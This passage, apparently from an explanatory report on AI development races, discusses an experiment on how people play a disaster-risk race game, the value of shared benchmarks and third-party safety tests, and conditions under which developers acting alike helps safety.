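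People don't necessarily play the game as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which people played a similar race with a maximum disaster risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In theory, the most common strategy at 60% is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, while at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. The experiment found no clear difference between these two risk levels. Players' later choices were linked to their own first move, their rival's last move and whether they were ahead. The researchers found these links by exploring the data afterwards, so the links need confirmation. If they are real, developers' early and visible choices could matter more than a precise estimate of the risk.

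### The benefits of a common yardstick

A common test lets customers compare developers' products even when those products differ. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that lasting benchmarks such as MMLU define what counts as progress and suggest what researchers should work on next.

A common test can also be more precise for the same money. Suppose ten developers can each afford to write 100 good questions. If a model answers 80% correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 8 points on one developer's questions, but about 2.5 points on all 1,000. Pooling the questions won't help if they all leave out the same skill, though. Developers may then give the result too much weight because they know everyone else uses it.

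A shared safety test could give Harrow some of the confidence it needs. If Harrow and Linden both publish results from the same demanding test, run by an outsider, each can see whether the other is still taking precautions, with more evidence than a pledge alone would provide.

The conditions in which acting alike is more likely to help are these:

- The common target matches what users need, and people with unusual needs still have other products to choose from.
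- No single developer decides what the target is.
- Users don't depend on one model still working when another fails, or developers have made the shared method much safer than the separate ones it replaced.
- A small lead is not enough to win everything, so developers who discover that they are close have less reason to cut corners.
- Each developer does better by staying safe as long as the others do, because of the risk itself or because of penalties for breaking a promise.
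- Developers can check that their rivals are keeping to the safe choice.
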